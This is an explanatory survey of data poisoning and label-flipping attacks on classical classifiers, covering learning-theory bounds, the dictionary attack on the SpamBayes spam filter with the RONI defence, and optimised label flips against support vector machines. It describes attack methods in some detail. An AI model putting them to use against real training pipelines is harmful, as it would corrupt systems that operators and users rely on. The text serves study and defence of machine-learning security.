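# Data poisoning and label flipping against learned classifiers, and the training methods that resist them

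## Threat model, terms and measures

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system in which someone adds, alters or removes training examples so that the resulting model makes errors that suit the attacker. In label flipping, the simplest form, the attacker changes only the examples' labels, for instance by marking spam messages as legitimate. Such attacks are possible because organisations train models on material they did not produce, such as scraped web pages, user reports and labels from crowdworkers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which industry practitioners feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning, though firm evidence on how attackers reach training data came later.

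Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate email, or the digits 0 to 9. In supervised learning, developers train a classifier on a set of examples called the training set. Each example has a list of numbers describing an input (its features) and a label naming the right class. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimize a loss, a number that grows with the model's mistakes on the training set. Developers then measure accuracy on test data kept out of training. This process assumes that the training set resembles the inputs the model will receive later, and poisoning violates that assumption. Evasion is a different attack, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model without interfering with training.

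### Goals, powers and knowledge

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error rate across the test data. Much of the literature calls it untargeted, or an availability attack, because people stop using a classifier that errs too often. A targeted attack aims to change the model's output on one or a few chosen test inputs. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who poisons a bank's data so that the model approves their loan. In a backdoor attack, the poison teaches the model to err whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The attacker therefore needs access both at training time, to insert the poison, and at test time, to insert the trigger.

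*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), illustrates the difference between indiscriminate and targeted poisoning with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed limit signs. Indiscriminate poisoning rotates the boundary between the classes until many stop signs fall on the wrong side. Targeted poisoning bends the boundary around a single stop sign, and nearly all the others are still classified correctly. According to the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), operators can usually spot an indiscriminate attack in their ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack is harder to detect this way because it barely changes those figures.

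An attacker can change the training set in four ways: flipping a label, inserting an example, deleting an example, or altering an example's features. Few attackers can do all four. A dishonest annotator can flip labels but cannot change the images. In an example from NIST, someone who uploads files to a malware-analysis platform controls the files but not their labels, which come from antivirus signatures. A clean-label attack works without control over labels, altering features while every label still looks correct to a person. Researchers study targeted poisoning mostly in this setting because a targeted attack is easy for someone who controls labels, since inserting a few examples with the wanted label can be enough. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that most backdoor attacks change both features and labels. The attacker adds the trigger to an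 image and relabels it.

The attack budget is the largest number, or share, of training examples that the attacker may change, add or remove. It does not limit how much each example may change, so one changed example can mean a few retouched pixels or an entirely new image. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who may shift up to *n* examples within set limits from one who may replace up to *n* examples with arbitrary points. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, limit four things: the number of training examples the attacker corrupts, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input.

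Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about them. Between these extremes, attackers commonly train a surrogate model on similar data, craft poison against it, and hope the poison also works on the real model. Cinà and colleagues call this black-box, while NIST calls it gray-box. Work on provable defences often assumes a white-box attacker. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), for example, assumes the attacker knows the architecture, initial weights, data and training settings, to cover the worst case. A proof against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same budget. An attack that works only with full knowledge, however, is weaker evidence of practical danger than one that works without it.

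### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

These pieces fit into one formula. Let $D$ be the clean training set, $\mathcal{B}(D)$ the collection of training sets that the attacker can make from it within the budget, and $V$ a set of clean inputs on which the attacker wants errors. An indiscriminate attacker solves

$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{B}(D)} L\big(V, \theta^{*}(D')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(D') \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \ell(D', \theta).$$

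The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest training loss $\ell$ on the data $D'$. In the outer problem, the attacker searches over training sets and scores each one by the loss $L$ of the model it would produce. Cinà and colleagues write this problem for an attacker who adds crafted examples to $D$; the set $\mathcal{B}(D)$ extends it to label flips and deletions.

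For a targeted attack, the outer problem becomes minimising $L(V, \theta^{*}) + L(V_t, \theta^{*})$, where $V_t$ contains the target inputs with the labels the attacker wants them to receive. The first term keeps the model accurate on other inputs so that nobody notices the attack. Goldblum and colleagues give a simpler version with only the second term.

Solving the problem takes a lot of compute because scoring a single candidate exactly requires a full training run. Early attacks therefore targeted models whose inner problem has an exact solution, such as the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. For neural networks, attackers approximate the inner problem with several training steps and work backwards through them to see how each poisoned example should change. Goldblum and colleagues interpret the other poisoning methods as quicker ways to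 approach the same optimum.

An attacker who can only flip labels has $2^m$ possible labellings to choose from when there are *m* examples in two classes. Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips can change one prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They showed that an efficient algorithm for this problem would also solve vertex cover, the problem of picking the fewest points in a network that touch every link.

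The problem's hardness in general does not guarantee that a particular dataset is safe. Among thousands of handwritten digits, the same researchers' tool found a test image of a 0 that two flipped labels could cause to be classified as a 4. Their criterion is that some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the target the wanted class. A given training algorithm might not choose that classifier, so the two flips show a potential vulnerability but do not demonstrate an attack on any particular learner.

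### A worked example

A poisoning attack on a nearest-mean classifier can be worked out by hand. The classifier averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closer average. Suppose each input is a single number, and the training examples are 1, 2 and 3 for class A and 7, 8 and 9 for class B. The boundary lies halfway between the two means, and retraining, the inner problem, means recalculating them. Suppose also that the attacker can make one change and wants inputs from class B to be classified as A.

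| Change to the training set | Mean of A | Mean of B | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Flip 7 to A | 3.25 | 8.5 | 5.875 |
| Flip 8 to A | 3.5 | 8 | 5.75 |
| Flip 9 to A | 3.75 | 7.5 | 5.625 |
| Insert 19, labelled A | 6.25 | 8 | 7.125 |

No single flip puts any of the six values on the wrong side of the boundary, but the insertion wrongly puts 7 on the A side. An inserted A example at *x* puts the boundary at 4.75 + *x*/8, so the attacker can move it further by choosing a larger *x*, up to 26, beyond which the mean of A exceeds the mean of B and the two sides swap. A flipped example keeps its features, so the range of the existing data limits how far it can move the boundary.

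Flips and insertions need separate budgets for this reason. Whichever two labels the attacker flips, the boundary stays between 3.4 and 6.6 and all six values are still classified correctly. A defence proven to withstand two flips could therefore give no protection against one insertion. Limits on the features also matter. If the system rejected any input outside the range 0 to 10, one insertion could move the boundary no further than 4 or 6, about as far as a flip can, and 7 would still be classified correctly.

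With three flips, the result depends on which labels are flipped. There are twenty ways to choose three of the six labels. Six of them reverse the classifier, so that it gets every value wrong. For example, flipping 1, 8 and 9 raises the mean of A to 5.5 and lowers the mean of B to 4. Another six leave every prediction right, and the remaining eight either make the two means equal or empty one of the classes. Random label noise, such as careless annotation, can produce any of the twenty, whereas an attacker picks one of the six that reverse the classifier.

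The same gap appears in real models. Cinà and colleagues report from early work on support vector machines that random flips can do far less damage than the best-chosen ones, and that finding the best ones is NP-hard, so attackers rely on approximations. Experiments with random flips are therefore weak evidence that a training method resists chosen flips. Learning theorists also distinguish the two when they derive lower bounds on any learner's error under corrupted data.

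### What a guarantee promises

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, distinguish two kinds of proof about defences. A distributional guarantee bounds the average test error, usually with high probability, assuming that clean training data and test data share a distribution. A pointwise certificate proves that no attack on the training set within a given budget changes the prediction on one particular test input. The largest budget for which the proof holds is that input's certified radius.

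A bound on average error may be enough for the operator of a spam filter who worries about indiscriminate attacks. It does little for a person whose own case the attacker has targeted, because an error rate of 1% can include that case. A pointwise certificate of the kind that Levine and Feizi prove gives a guarantee for an individual prediction and needs no assumption about distributions. If the training set is already poisoned but the clean set lies within the certified radius, the prediction is the same one the clean set would have given. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

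Clean accuracy is accuracy on test data when nobody has attacked the training set. Certified accuracy at a given attack budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it is proven that no attack within that budget can change the prediction. It cannot rise as the budget grows. Median certified robustness is the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. For the nearest-mean classifier tested on the same six values, certified accuracy is 100% at two flips and 0% at three, so its median certified robustness is two flips.

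Certified accuracy is pessimistic because, as Levine and Feizi note, it lets the attacker use the whole budget separately against each test input. Against one insertion, the nearest-mean classifier has a certified accuracy of 0%. Inserting a B example at 41 shifts the mean of B so far that 7, 8 and 9 are classified as A, and inserting an A example at 27 causes 1, 2 and 3 to be classified as B. Yet no single insertion causes more than four of the six inputs to be misclassified. Certified accuracy suits a targeted attack, where only one input matters, but understates the accuracy that would remain after an indiscriminate attack.

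A larger certified radius often comes with lower clean accuracy. The defence in *Deep Partition Aggregation* trains many models on separate parts of the training set and takes a vote. On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, Levine and Feizi measured 95.85% clean accuracy and a median certified robustness of 448 with 1,200 parts. With 3,000 parts, the median rose to 509 and clean accuracy fell to 93.36%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, using 1,000 parts reduced clean accuracy to 44.52%. The model got fewer than half of the test images right before any attack, so it has no median certified robustness.

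Rose and Oprea object to the single radius that most certificates report, because the number of corrupted examples a prediction can withstand depends on how far each one may move. They instead map all the combinations of number and distance that a prediction can withstand.

### Counting the changes

The figures of 448 and 509 count insertions and deletions. Levine and Feizi measure a general attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets, which is the number of examples that appear in only one of the two. Altering an example is one deletion and one insertion, so it counts as two. A label flip also counts as two, because relabelling the value 9 from B to A deletes the example (9, B) and inserts (9, A). A certificate of 509 therefore guarantees stability against 254 flips. When the attacker can only flip labels, Levine and Feizi count each flip as one, and a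 variant of their defence for that case reaches a median certificate of 645 flips on MNIST with the same 3,000 parts.

Other researchers count changes differently. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, count each modified, deleted or inserted example as one change. Their certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at 100 changes thus covers attacks that would count as 200 under the symmetric difference. In Rose and Oprea's framework, the attacker can only replace examples. Rose and Oprea also show that the factor of two can affect how many parts of the training set an attack disturbs. When a hash of an example's content decides which part it joins, a replacement can remove an example from one part and put its substitute into another, so *m* replacements can disturb up to 2*m* parts.

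Gupta and colleagues define robustness as the smallest number of flips that can succeed, and note that some authors prefer the largest number that cannot, which is one less. The nearest-mean classifier has a robustness of three flips by the first definition and two by the second.

Counts are also hard to interpret without the size of the training set. The 645 flips on MNIST are about 1.1% of the training labels. For CIFAR-10, the best median that Levine and Feizi report against insertions and deletions is nine, or roughly 0.02% of the training images.

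## Limits from learning theory and the first poisoned spam filters (1985–2008)

About twenty years before researchers poisoned a working spam filter, learning theorists were asking how much bad data any learner could tolerate. They used the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this framework, an unknown rule, the target, gives every input its correct label. The learner receives labelled examples drawn at random and outputs a hypothesis, its estimate of the target. With high probability, the hypothesis must disagree with the target on at most a share ε of future inputs, whatever the distribution of inputs and whichever rule in a known class is the target. Valiant's original framework assumes that every training label is correct. Theorists then dropped that assumption in several ways and found that the lowest error a learner can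 guarantee depends heavily on how much the adversary can choose.

### Random label noise

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied random label noise with no adversary. Inputs are drawn from the true distribution, and each label is then flipped at random with the same probability η, below one half. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections. An inspection occasionally misses a smuggler's goods or catches an innocent traveller with contraband that someone else hid in the luggage.

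Angluin and Laird's learner picks the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training labels. A hypothesis that is wrong on a share *d* of inputs disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: when the hypothesis is wrong and the label is right, or when the hypothesis is right and the label has flipped. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

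The target has *d* = 0, so it disagrees less often than any other rule. Given enough examples, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the target for any η below one half. More noise only increases the number of examples needed, which in their proof grows with the inverse square of 1 − 2η, so 40% noise requires sixteen times as many examples as 10% noise.

Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples can be computationally hard. Angluin and Laird proved that deciding whether any rule stays within a given number of disagreements is NP-complete, even for rules that only check whether certain yes/no features are all present. Their proof uses vertex cover, the network problem that Gupta and colleagues later used for label flips. For some classes of rules, Angluin and Laird found an efficient method that avoids this search.

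The guarantee also requires the flip probability to be the same for every input, and Angluin and Laird give an example where it fails without this condition. Input *a* makes up 10% of the data and input *b* the other 90%, and both are truly positive. Random noise flips 60% of the labels on *a* and 48% of those on *b*, so fewer than half of all labels are wrong. But the target disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that calls *a* negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner picks the wrong rule. Even if every label on *b* is right, flipping 60% of the labels on *a* makes the learner misclassify every *a*, although only 6% of all labels are wrong. A method that withstands 40% random flips can therefore fail when an attacker flips 6% of the labels and concentrates them on one kind of input.

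### Malicious noise and the two rival rules

In 1985, Valiant introduced the malicious noise model, in which each training example is clean with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an adversary who knows the target, the distribution and the learner's internal state supplies any input with any label. Valiant suspected that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates", and Kearns and Li proved him largely right in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. They showed that, for almost any class of rules, a learner can keep its error below ε only if the noise rate is less than ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, a noise rate of η forces an error of about η/(1 − η).

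A small example shows the argument. Suppose that one newsletter makes up a ninth of all email, and that two possible rules differ only in whether they label it spam or legitimate. An adversary supplies 100 of 1,000 training examples. The 900 clean examples include about 100 copies of the newsletter with the right label, and the adversary adds 100 copies with the opposite label. The training set then contains about 100 copies with each label whichever rule is true, so neither more data nor more computation can help the learner. If its hypothesis always gives the same input the same answer, it has to assign the newsletter one label, and under one of the two rules it gets every copy wrong, an error of 11.1%. In general, if the adversary supplies a fraction η of the examples and the newsletter makes up a fraction ε of email, the labels tie when (1 − η)ε = η, which gives ε = η/(1 − η).

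Kearns and Li's own version measures error separately on positive and negative examples, so their proof needs four inputs, and the rival rules disagree on two of them. They also state the result as a limit on noise, and explain that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error in the data (the formula gives 9.1%).

The theorem limits what can be guaranteed for a learner without any knowledge of the distribution, and it should not be read as a forecast for real datasets. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2018) note that the proof relies on wrong labels and a carefully chosen distribution, which in this example means a newsletter that appears with just the right frequency. Later work derives bounds that depend on how difficult each prediction is.

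A learner can nearly reach the limit, again by choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The target disagrees only with poisoned examples, which make up a share η of the training set, so the chosen hypothesis disagrees with at most that share. In the worst case, all of its disagreements are with clean examples, which gives an error rate of η/(1 − η), the same fraction as before, apart from sampling error. Kearns and Li proved a weaker guarantee, for noise rates below ε/4.

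### Nasty noise

Under malicious noise, chance decides which examples the adversary can replace. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) let the adversary choose them after seeing the whole clean sample. This "nasty" adversary can replace up to a fraction of about η of the examples with any others. Kearns and Li had mentioned such an adversary in passing. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) examines how much power this choice adds to the adversary.

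When η is small, it nearly doubles the damage to a learner that outputs a fixed rule. Bshouty and colleagues proved that no such learner can guarantee an error below 2η. (One online copy of their abstract reverses the inequality.) In the example, the newsletter can now make up a fifth of all email. The clean sample of 1,000 contains 200 copies, the adversary relabels 100 of them, and the learner again faces a tie. Its error is 20% under one of the two rules. Malicious noise could not have produced a tie on a message this common, because about 180 correct copies would have remained against 100 false ones.

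The fewest-disagreements learner matches this bound too. Its hypothesis may be wrong on a share η of the training examples and on the share η that the adversary removed.

The adversary in this example only flipped labels, so flipping alone is enough to force the full 2η error. Letting the adversary rewrite features as well does not increase the worst-case error for a learner that outputs a fixed rule.

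That last condition matters more than the early papers suggest. A hypothesis that tosses a fair coin for each newsletter is wrong only half the time, whichever rival rule is true. The preprint *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows how far coin tosses can help in general. Under malicious noise, they halve the best achievable error, from η/(1 − η) to η/(2(1 − η)). Under nasty noise, they reduce it from 2η to 1.5η, or to η if the adversary can only flip labels. The table gives the values for η = 0.1, assuming unlimited data.

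| Noise model | What the adversary chooses | Lowest error, fixed rule | Lowest error, coin tosses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification | Nothing | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Malicious | The content of a random 10% of examples | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty, labels only | Which 10% of labels to flip | 20% | 10% |
| Nasty | Which 10% of examples to replace, and with what | 20% | 15% |

Kearns and Li's own construction contradicts their claim that all their results also hold for randomized hypotheses. A hypothesis that labels the two disputed inputs by coin toss has an error of ε/2 on the positives and ε/2 on the negatives, which is within the tolerance they claimed was unreachable. Papers that quote η/(1 − η) or 2η as a limit on every learner make the same mistake, because both limits apply to learners that output fixed rules.

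Most of Blanc's new learners are efficient only if they can call on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements, a search that Angluin and Laird showed to be hard. The sender of the newsletter also still loses half of their mail when the learner tosses a coin. But Blanc shows that the learner needs to keep tossing coins only when some single input, like the newsletter, is common. Otherwise, it can toss them once, in advance, and end up with a fixed rule about as accurate as the random one.

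If the learner also receives a clean sample of unlabeled inputs, Blanc's bound for nasty noise drops from 1.5η to η, because the adversary can no longer mislead the learner about which inputs are common.

### Attacks on spam filters

Spam filters were a natural first target for real attacks because they learn from email, which anyone can send, and spammers make money when a filter fails. In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, showed at the MIT Spam Conference how to use one Bayesian filter against another. He sent many copies of a spam message padded with random words, and trained a second filter on which copies got through. The second filter learned which words made the first one accept spam. This was an evasion attack, since it left the victim's training set unchanged, though people sometimes list it among the early poisoning attacks. It showed that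 an outsider could find out what a filter had learned without seeing inside it.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley classified attacks in three ways. An attack is causative if it influences training and exploratory if it only probes the finished model. It is also either targeted or indiscriminate. Finally, it violates integrity if it lets bad inputs through, or availability if it makes the system unusable by blocking good ones. Graham-Cumming's attack was exploratory and violated integrity. In this scheme, an attack that blocks a single legitimate message is both targeted and an availability violation, though later writers often merge availability attacks with indiscriminate ones.

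The same group then attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008). SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in training messages of each kind. Let $s_w$ be the share of training spam that contains the word *w*, and $h_w$ the share of legitimate training email that contains it. The score is

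$$\frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w},$$

with a correction that pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards 0.5. To classify a message, the filter takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines them into one number between 0 and 1. A low number means legitimate, a high one means spam, and SpamBayes marks the messages in between as unsure.

The attacker sends spam that contains a whole dictionary. The spam label on these messages is correct, so this is a clean-label attack, and a check for wrong labels cannot detect it. The damage comes from the features, because every ordinary word in the dictionary now appears in more spam, which raises its spam score.

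The attack works mainly through less common words, the names and technical terms that mark out one person's correspondence. Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "turbine" appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its score, leaving out the correction, is 0. Adding 101 dictionary messages, about 1% of the enlarged training set, puts the word in 2% of the spam, compared with 0.4% of the legitimate email, and raises its score to 0.83. If the more common word "meeting" appears in 500 legitimate messages and 25 spam messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.05 to 0.20, so it still counts as evidence of legitimate email.

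Nelson and colleagues tried several word lists. With a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email, a rate at which few people would keep using it. Each attack message contained the whole list, though, so 101 of them held about nine million words, or roughly 900 for every ordinary message in a training set of 10,000. A limit on message length would have weakened the attack considerably, just as a limit on feature values weakened the insertion attack in the nearest-mean example.

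They also ran a targeted version, the focused attack, which aims to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam filled with words the message is likely to contain. Guessing 30% of the message's words changed its classification in 60% of cases.

SpamBayes did much worse under this attack than the theory says it had to. An attacker who adds 1% of the training data and leaves the rest alone resembles the malicious adversary, and for η = 0.01 the unavoidable error of a fixed rule, such as a trained SpamBayes filter, is about 1%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with its training data would do little worse than that, provided it had enough data and some available rule sorted the clean email perfectly. SpamBayes got 36% of legitimate email wrong, which is 18% of all email if half of it is legitimate. It counts each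 word separately rather than looking for the rule with the fewest mistakes, and a single message can shift tens of thousands of word scores. The lower bounds limit how well the best fixed rule can do but don't cap the error of a worse one, so they could not have predicted how badly this filter would do. The attacker needed only a public word list, not the near-omniscience assumed in the proofs.

### Reject on negative impact

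Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The simpler one leaves the training set unchanged and resets the score thresholds that separate legitimate, unsure and spam messages. They reasoned that the attack raises the scores of all email but may not change how messages rank against each other. With the new thresholds, the filter classified most legitimate messages correctly, but it marked almost all spam as unsure.

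The other defence, called reject on negative impact (RONI), is a form of sanitization. It tests each new message for harm before the filter may learn from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from email the filter already holds.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
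4. Repeat with fresh draws, five in all, and reject the candidate if the average harm is too large.

The test is sensitive because the training sets are small. One message in a training set of 21 can change a filter a lot, while one in 10,000 barely changes it.

In the experiment, every dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate test messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these numbers caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the defence works against the original dictionary attack, but weaker evidence that it does no harm when nobody attacks, because zero errors in 120 trials is compatible with a true rejection rate of about 2%, and the researchers could see the gap before they set the threshold. They did not test the defence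 against an attacker who knew about it and sent shorter word lists to stay below the threshold.

This screening requires a lot of retraining. Each candidate message needs five small training runs with it included, plus five without it unless the filter reuses those from earlier candidates, so screening 10,000 messages takes at least 50,000 runs. This is practical for SpamBayes, which only has to count words, but not for a model that takes hours to train. Later outlier filters avoid retraining by looking at where an example lies among the others.

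RONI also needs email that the attacker has not touched. If the pool already contains dictionary messages, some can end up among the 20 training messages. The resulting filter then has little accuracy left to lose when the candidate is added. Someone therefore has to confirm that the starting pool is clean, and the pool has to keep resembling the email that people receive.

Even with a clean pool, the defence missed the focused attack entirely. A focused message harms the filtering of one future email, which is not among the 50 test messages, so the average barely changes. To catch the attack, the defender would have to test on messages like the targeted email, but only the attacker knows which email that is.

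## Attacks that choose which labels to flip in support vector machines (2011–2015)

The attackers of SpamBayes relied on word lists and never calculated which training examples would do the most damage. Between 2011 and 2015, researchers in Cagliari, Tübingen and Munich tried to do this for the support vector machine (SVM) by working out which labels an attacker should flip, assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the learner and can flip at most *L* labels.

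An SVM gives each input a score, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and the sign of the score decides between two classes, labelled −1 and +1. An example's margin is $y f(x)$, its label times its score. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with distance from the boundary. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, is zero for margins of at least 1 and rises in a straight line below that. Training minimises

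$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

The first term favours a wide gap between the classes, and *C* sets how heavily training mistakes are penalised. This is a quadratic programme (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), which standard software can solve.

The same score is also a weighted sum over the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C.$$

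The kernel *k* measures how similar two inputs are. A linear kernel gives a straight boundary, while the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\|x - x'\|^2)$, decreases with the distance between inputs and allows a curved boundary. The support vectors are the examples with a weight $\alpha_i$ above zero, and removing the others would not change the classifier. An example deep inside its own class has weight 0 and therefore no influence. If its label is flipped, it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, and training gives it the maximum weight, *C*, unless the boundary moves to accommodate it.

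### Why the worst flips are hard to find

Let *y* be the true labels, *z* the labels after the attack, and $f_z$ the SVM trained on *z*, with $w_z$ as its *w*. The attacker solves

$$\max_{z \in \{-1,+1\}^n}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w_z\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i f_z(x_i)\big) \quad \text{with at most } L \text{ of the } z_i \ne y_i.$$

The SVM learns from the false labels, and the attacker evaluates it on the same training inputs with their true labels. These inputs substitute for future inputs, which the attacker cannot see.

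Each flip can change the classifier and therefore the effect of every other flip, so the attacker cannot score the labels one at a time and take the top *L*. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tried to check all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations of 20 flips among 300 examples. They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

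Xiao, Xiao and Eckert cite a proof that even the simplest linear two-level problems are NP-hard. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, classify the task as an NP-hard subset selection problem with SVM training inside it. Both arguments rely on the hardness of a general class, but a special case can be easier than its class, so neither proves that choosing which labels to flip is NP-hard. The large number of possible combinations doesn't prove it either. A later proof by Gupta and colleagues deals with label flips directly, though it concerns a single prediction and any linear classifier that fits the labels.

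### How alfa works

The problem has two levels because the attacker wants a high loss while the learner minimises it. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert removed this conflict by changing the attacker's goal. Their adversarial label flip attack, alfa, selects labels that the original SVM fits badly and the retrained SVM fits well. To fit such labels, the retrained SVM must have moved a long way from the original. Training lowers the retrained SVM's loss on the false labels, which is now also what the attacker wants, so the two levels merge into one problem.

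Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the original SVM's hinge losses on example *i* with its true label and with its flipped label. Let $u_i'$ and $v_i'$ be the same losses for the new SVM, and let $q_i$ be 1 if the attacker flips the label and 0 if not. The attack minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-q_i)\,u_i' + q_i\,v_i'\big] - C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-q_i)\,u_i + q_i\,v_i\big], \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \le L.$$

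Yes-or-no variables make this an integer programme, which is again NP-hard in general. So alfa lets each $q_i$ be any fraction from 0 to 1 and alternates between two easier problems:

1. Hold the classifier fixed and solve for the flips. The losses are now constants and the objective is linear in *q*, so this is a linear programme.
2. Hold the flips fixed and solve for the classifier. Each example enters the training set twice, once with each label, with weights $1-q_i$ and $q_i$. This is a quadratic programme, much like ordinary SVM training.

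When the fractions stop changing, the attacker flips the *L* labels with the largest $q_i$.

If every flip costs the same, the linear programme amounts to sorting. Each example gets the score

$$(v_i - u_i) - (v_i' - u_i'),$$

and the best choice sets $q_i$ to 1 for the *L* highest positive scores and to 0 for the rest, so the fractions mostly disappear again. In the first round the new losses all start at zero. The attack therefore begins with the examples that lie furthest on the correct side of the boundary, and later rounds correct this choice according to how the SVM responds.

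Suppose two examples have margins of 3 and 0.5 under the original SVM. Their first scores are 4 and 1, so alfa ranks the first example higher for flipping. After retraining, their margins, measured with the true labels, are 2.5 and −2. The SVM's output has changed little for the first example, but the second is now on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The scores become 0.5 and 4, so alfa ranks the second example higher in the next round.

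Neither step can raise the objective, so the procedure converges, though not necessarily to the best set of flips. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that it usually took five to ten rounds, and about three seconds for 300 examples.

### Other ways to search

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compared alfa with three other methods. The first, alfa-cr, returns to the original objective, the loss of the retrained SVM on the true labels. It lets labels take continuous values, such as 0.3 instead of −1 or +1, and raises the loss by gradient ascent, which takes small steps in the direction of steepest increase. To find that direction, it calculates how the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset *b* respond to a tiny change in each label, assuming that no example moves between zero, intermediate and maximum weight. Since real steps break this assumption, the attacker retrains the SVM after each one. At regular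 intervals, the method flips the labels that have changed most, increasing the number of flips by one each time until it reaches *L*.

A geometric shortcut, alfa-tilt, tries to rotate the boundary as far as possible. It draws a random boundary and flips labels that would pull the SVM towards it, preferring examples that the original SVM classifies confidently. After many draws, it keeps the set of flips that produced the largest angle. (The published formula maximises the cosine of the angle, which would give the smallest rotation, but the description makes the intention clear.)

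The correlated-cluster attack starts from a few random single flips and grows each into a larger set, one flip at a time, without using gradients. It tests candidate flips by retraining the SVM and counting its mistakes on the true labels. The attacker keeps only the best sets and, when a set exceeds *L* flips, reverses one of them. Counting mistakes directly, rather than using a substitute as alfa does, requires a training run for every candidate.

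### What the flips did to test error

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured how many labels an attacker must flip before an SVM does no better than guessing. That point is 50% error, because their test sets held equal numbers of each class. They used ten public datasets and averaged over 60 repetitions. They compared alfa with random flips and with a furthest-first attack, which flips the labels of the examples furthest from the original boundary. The table shows the share of labels flipped at 50% error for four of the datasets, with 200 training examples.

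| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest-first | Linear: alfa | RBF: random | RBF: furthest-first | RBF: alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | 41.5% | 18.8% | 17.3% | 16.3% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| covtype | 37.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| dna | 42.5% | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| letter | 40.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |

Alfa needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets with the RBF kernel, but it was clearly best on only four with the linear kernel. Furthest-first flipping was best on another four, random flipping was best on dna, and the remaining dataset was a tie. The paper's claim that alfa needs fewer flips than the other attacks with both kernels is therefore too strong.

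With the RBF kernel, error reached 50% on five of the ten datasets with under 10% of labels flipped, but on three of these five, including covtype, the plotted error rates start at 35% or more. Those classifiers were poor before the attack, perhaps because the researchers fixed *C* at 1 instead of tuning it. On covtype, the share of labels that alfa had to flip with the RBF kernel also rose from 1.4% with 100 training examples to 3.9% with 300, so percentages from such small sets may not carry over to large ones.

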